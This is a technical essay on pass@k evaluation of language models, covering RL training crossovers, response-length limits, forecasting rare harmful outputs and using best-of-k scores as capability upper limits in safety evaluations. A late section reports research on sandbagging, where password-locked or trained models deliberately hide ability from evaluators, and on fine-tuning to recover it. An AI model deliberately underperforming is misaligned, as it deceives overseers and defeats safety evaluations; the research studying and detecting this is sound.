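The cause of the gain is harder to identify. Yue and colleagues accept that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add ability, and Cai and colleagues didn't test training on those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 15.2% on MATH500 with a single attempt, although Wen and colleagues had relied on the same model to judge other models' reasoning. A tight limit on response length could explain that score, in which case part of the gain might come from shorter solutions.

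### How response limits create and hide crossings

Evaluators set a maximum response length, and a response that reaches it before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer responses than trained ones, so a tight limit usually lowers their scores more. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect by testing DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. In a crossover, the trained model leads at small k and trails at large k.

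| Limit in tokens | Base model's responses cut off | Trained model's responses cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible, but could be chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Statistically supported |

More than half of the trained model's lead at the shortest limit disappeared once the limit was long enough for the base model to finish. A short limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming exercises with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had more of their responses cut off than the base model did, and they trailed it at every k. With 8,000 tokens, both led at one attempt, and the results did not support a loss for either.

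### Testing the whole curve

A graph with two crossing lines is weak evidence of a real crossing. The points at k = 100 and k = 101 come from almost the same calculation on the same samples, so a long run of points where the difference between the lines is below zero is little more evidence than one such point. Separate error bars at each k don't account for this dependence.

Yang therefore tests the whole difference curve. For each problem, Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages over problems. To estimate how much this average could vary by chance, Yang gives each problem a random weight, uses that weight at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

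Yang applied this test to nine public models with limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one, based on Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. It passed narrowly, with the top of the band less than 0.1 points below zero, and no longer passed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

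These tests could easily have missed real crossings. Yang estimates that the test of ProRL with 1,000 problems had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size observed, and that raising this to 80% would take 8,000 problems. As with other scores, adding problems helps more than drawing extra samples from the same ones. For DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens, a test with about a million samples would detect the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with 1,000.

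Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and gave each model 128 attempts at each problem with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Difference from base at k = 1 | Difference from base at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
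| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Both smaller models fell behind somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. So ProRL's long training didn't prevent a loss on competition mathematics, regardless of any gains on puzzles. The evidence didn't establish a loss for either of the larger models.

Size may not explain the difference, because the two small models share one base model, the two larger ones share another, and their training also differed. Both base models had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions, unlike most of the base models in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests.

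### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang also looked at which problems cause the late loss. Problems with the same success rate before training did not have similar rates afterwards, as they would if training simply weakened the model on hard problems. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other.

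This split matters far more at large k than at k = 1. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.01 per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). At 0.0001, the chance is 2.5%. Suppose two problems start at 0.01, and training raises one to 0.07 and lowers the other to 0.0001. The average success probability more than triples, from 0.01 to 0.035, but the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

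On the competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems (3.1% of the total) that the base model had solved at least once. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that the base model hadn't, and ProRL solved 11, so each had a net loss of about 2 points at k = 128. Across all pairs of models with crossings, problems lost in this way made up 2% to 3% of the test.

Yang reports that removing them makes every crossing disappear. Leaving out every problem that a model lost is bound to improve its result, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the losses are also bad luck. If a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 1 in 128, it will fail all of 128 attempts 37% of the time.

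The outputs are better evidence that something went wrong in training. More than 99% of the attempts at the lost problems ended normally with an answer, so the length limit didn't cause the failures. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. About half the time, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. On one olympiad problem whose answer is 179/250, a trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, even after identifying the overlap between regions that leads to the right answer.

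In an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL had lost 22 problems, and 13 of them were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Yang took nine persistently lost problems and gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and succeeded 17% of the time when given 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution.

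### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to show what causes a loss, so Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different settings, and the fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference solutions. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

With one attempt per problem, the GRPO version with groups of eight scored 23 points higher than the base model, and the fine-tuned version scored 12 points higher. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model out of 3,000, while the fine-tuned version solved 24 more.

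The fine-tuned version's lead is statistically clear at every k. The GRPO losses are less certain. Only the version with groups of eight met the criterion for a crossing, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four versions include zero. Even if the losses are real, they are at most 0.6 points. DeepScaleR and ProRL also trained for at least 17 times as many steps as these runs, so longer training might give a different result.

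The GRPO versions also gave far fewer distinct answers. In 256 attempts per problem, the base model produced an average of 18.2 distinct answers, the fine-tuned version 8.6, and the GRPO versions about four. Wu and colleagues found that final answers became less varied even in some models whose token choices had become less predictable.

Before drawing the extra samples, Yang tried to predict the results at k = 4,096 from 256 attempts per problem. For the fine-tuned version and one of the GRPO versions, the best estimate had the wrong sign. Two problems with success probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 will probably both yield no successes in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second has a 4% chance.

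### What a high pass@k shows about a base model

If a base model solves a problem within k attempts and the solution is sound, its probability of success on each attempt is unlikely to be far below 1/k. One success in 256 attempts is good evidence that this probability is above 0.0002. This is useful to a developer who plans to train the model, because training with pass-or-fail rewards can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, uses pass@k with many samples on hard problems because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary widely between samples.

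A high pass@k doesn't show that there are conditions under which the base model solves the problem reliably. Someone has to find those conditions, as Karan and Du did with their sampling method. A developer also can't use pass@k to predict which problems will improve with training, since two problems that the base model solved at the same rate had success rates of 82% and zero afterward.

On ordinary mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues are probably right that most of the gain in single-attempt scores comes from the model more often producing solutions it could already find. Their broader claim, that this kind of training doesn't add new abilities, doesn't fit the *Manufactoria* result, unless a success probability below 1 in 4,000 counts as an ability. The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is mixed. The supported losses are about 2 points or less and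 appear in only some models.

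## Using the best output as an upper limit on what a model can do

A high pass@k shows that a model can sometimes solve a problem, but safety evaluators often need evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it strengthened its protections against cyberattacks because the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, given "the right tools and access". Such a threshold concerns the most a model could do for a determined user, so evaluators want an upper limit on its ability.

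Even if every success is genuine, the best of k attempts gives only a lower bound on what a model could do with better elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, sampling and training that bring out its best performance. It is the best result that one evaluator happened to get. Evaluators may be tempted to use it as an upper limit because it needs no new tools or training, and because it seems cautious to use a score higher than the average.

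The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists choosing the best of several responses as one of five elicitation techniques. The others are better prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, software that guides the model through repeated revisions or decisions, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

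More attempts alone can raise the best score considerably. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, repeated attempts at real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. Treating the best of five as an upper limit would have missed almost half of the issues the model solved in 250 attempts.

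As with Codex, such gains depend on recognising the successes. When Brown and colleagues increased the attempts at each mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried several methods for picking one answer without the answer key, and the largest improvement from the extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### What 100 failures can rule out

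Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at an item. If its success probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3%. (For any large number of failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number.)

A model with a true success rate at the 3% upper bound would have a 95% chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts. This is because the bound is the value of p at which 100 attempts all fail only 5% of the time, and the same probability applies to the next hundred. So however many attempts fail in a row, the evaluator can't rule out that the model would probably succeed at least once in the same number of further attempts. This is the worst case that fits the data, not a prediction.

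An evaluator can rule out success somewhat more confidently when the attacker has fewer attempts. After 100 failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 26% for an attacker with ten attempts. To bring that bound below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker has, or roughly 5,800 failures for an attacker with 100 attempts.

Testing more items doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 50 items, the upper bound on its average success probability is about 0.06%. But the model could have that average by having a 3% success probability on one item and zero on the rest. In that case, another 100 attempts at every item would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

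The bound also applies only to the settings the evaluator used. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, for short stories and practical advice about ten kinds of difficulty. None of the 100 outputs from each model solved the problem through coincidence or the supernatural, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0% to 3.6% for each model. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

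The study was small, one person labelled all the outputs, and listing examples is a different task from writing a story. Still, it clearly shows that a low upper limit under one kind of prompt may not hold under another. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out.

### Predicting thousands of attempts from a few

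Evaluators can rarely afford as many attempts as users will make, so they try to predict pass@k at large k from smaller samples. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the scores often followed a simple curve:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and test. An exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose scores on formal proofs didn't fit the curve well. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but the Pythia models solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts.

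When pass@k is high, this formula means that the failure rate falls as a power of k. This is surprisingly slow, because the chance that every attempt fails on a single item is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual mathematics problems and harmful requests, and showed that the average failure rate across items falls more slowly because a few items are extremely hard.

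The mathematics is short. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If the density of items with success probability p is about C × p^(b−1) near zero, averaging e^(−kp) over the items gives

average failure rate ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of factorials. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for instance, b and C are both 1 and the exact average is 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in k requires this pattern of hard items. That explains why attacks on one Llama 3 model succeeded faster than a power law would predict. The attackers could break through on every request within their budget, so the test had no extremely hard items.

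The same result shows why extrapolation is risky. Suppose a test has four equal groups of items, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. A second test is the same, except that the model can never solve the items in the hardest group.

| Attempts per item (k) | Pass@k, hardest group at 0.0001 | Pass@k, hardest group impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 43.2% |
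| 1,000 | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| 100,000 | 100.0% | 75.0% |

On the first test, each tenfold increase in attempts up to 10,000 adds 23 to 25 points, because the model solves most of one more group. At 100 attempts, scores on the two tests differ by a quarter of a point, which would be almost impossible to detect. At 10,000, they differ by 16 points.

Fitting a line to the early part of such a curve works badly. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the method treats scores at neighbouring values of k as independent, although they come from the same samples. Another is that the curve may only start to follow a power law at values of k beyond the data.

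Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities across items follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They find the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. The result is

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also spend each new attempt on the item with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest items determine pass@k at large k.

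The forecasts were compared with results from 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. The beta method came closest to the true scores across models and datasets. An older method that also fitted a distribution consistently underestimated the scores at large k, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than overestimating them.

However, a beta distribution gives every item some chance of success, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. That prediction would be right for the first test in the table but wrong for the second. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted beta distribution may not match the real one, and that with 10,000 samples per problem they couldn't measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

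Yang's forecasts from 256 attempts per problem placed the GRPO models' crossings at about 200 to 320 attempts, close to the measured 180 to 230. At 4,096 attempts, some of the forecast differences had the wrong sign. The 90% intervals contained all the measured differences, but they were about 6 points wide, while the differences were less than 1 point. Once k exceeds the number of attempts per item, the data constrain the forecast less, and it depends increasingly on the assumed distribution.

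### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A deployed model receives many different requests, so a developer who has tested 900 may want to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 is to produce a particular harmful output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) convert each tested request's probability of producing that output, p, to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest-scoring requests and fit a straight line between their scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 90,000 gives the forecast.

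In tests on instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, starting from 100 requests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The forecasts are useful for spotting trouble early, but the margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%.

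Most of these tests calculated the probability of one exact sentence from the model's token probabilities, without drawing samples. This method can measure probabilities far too small to show up in a few hundred samples, but it misses other sentences that reveal the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

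The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which is not true when an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to newer estimates of each request's risk. It forecasts the chance that at least one of n requests will exceed a chosen risk level. For example, if one request in 10,000 exceeds that level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 requests will.

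### Skills that repeated sampling can miss

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid skills in models to see which methods could recover them. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter programming model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model's. The researchers scored only one output per problem, but drawing more without the password would probably have measured the weaker model's best score.

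They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming, training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem could also restore performance on others. When there were no good solutions to copy but the researchers could grade the model's outputs, reinforcement learning often worked too.

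Fine-tuning recovered less of a model's hidden ability when many of the example solutions were wrong, however many examples there were. This could become a problem if the model's hidden ability is greater than the ability of the people who write the examples.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team tried to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. But training on a single correct answer from the affected test restored full performance in both underperforming models. Training on answers from other tests didn't work.

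The same training also improved some of the honest models. This caused false alarms for a team trying to detect hidden skills, but an evaluator who wants the highest score a model can reach would welcome the improvement. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on correct answers as a strong method for recovering hidden skills, and the most widely used.

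If a model deliberately underperforms, a low best score does not show that its ability is low. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that more data can improve accuracy whether training brings out an existing skill or adds one. It proposes measuring how much information about the task the training stores in the model. One example contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so if training on it greatly improves the model's programming, the model almost certainly had the skill already. After thousands of examples, the source of a gain is less clear.

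For a safety decision, who could fine-tune the model may matter more than whether fine-tuning recovers skills or teaches new ones. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it, so the evaluator should include fine-tuning in either case. If outsiders can only send prompts, the relevant limit is what they could achieve with tools, better prompts and more attempts.

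### What evaluators report

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks, often give averages over a few attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 of 100% on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench (*Section 3*). For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic averaged its benchmark results over five trials, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. Scores from the same card on FrontierCode, a programming test, are also averages of five attempts (Digital Applied, 2026).

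OpenAI has reported best-of-k scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays these figures, gives 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so it must have failed many of the same tasks each time. The scores don't show whether a different prompt or tool would have helped it solve those tasks.

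Outside evaluators also use both kinds of score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of cybersecurity tests and reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another set at least once. In a third set, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. A zero like this is stronger evidence of a model's limits when the model has made more attempts. The upper bound on the success probability is 45% after five failures at a challenge and 3% after 100.

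In the summary of its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help, but it doesn't set a number of attempts. The institute's post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of work would gain.

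Papers often omit the settings readers need to judge what a model can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Of all full-text papers, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general.

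Several small shortfalls in elicitation can add up to a large one. In Gringras and Salahshoor's example, if each of nine settings lowers a model's performance by 10%, only 39% remains. This assumes that the effects are independent, but one good setting can partly make up for a bad one. They also cite METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version.

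The median paper in the audit tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that gave their test dates, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect errors in estimating the other papers' test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a current model with good elicitation would turn into successes.
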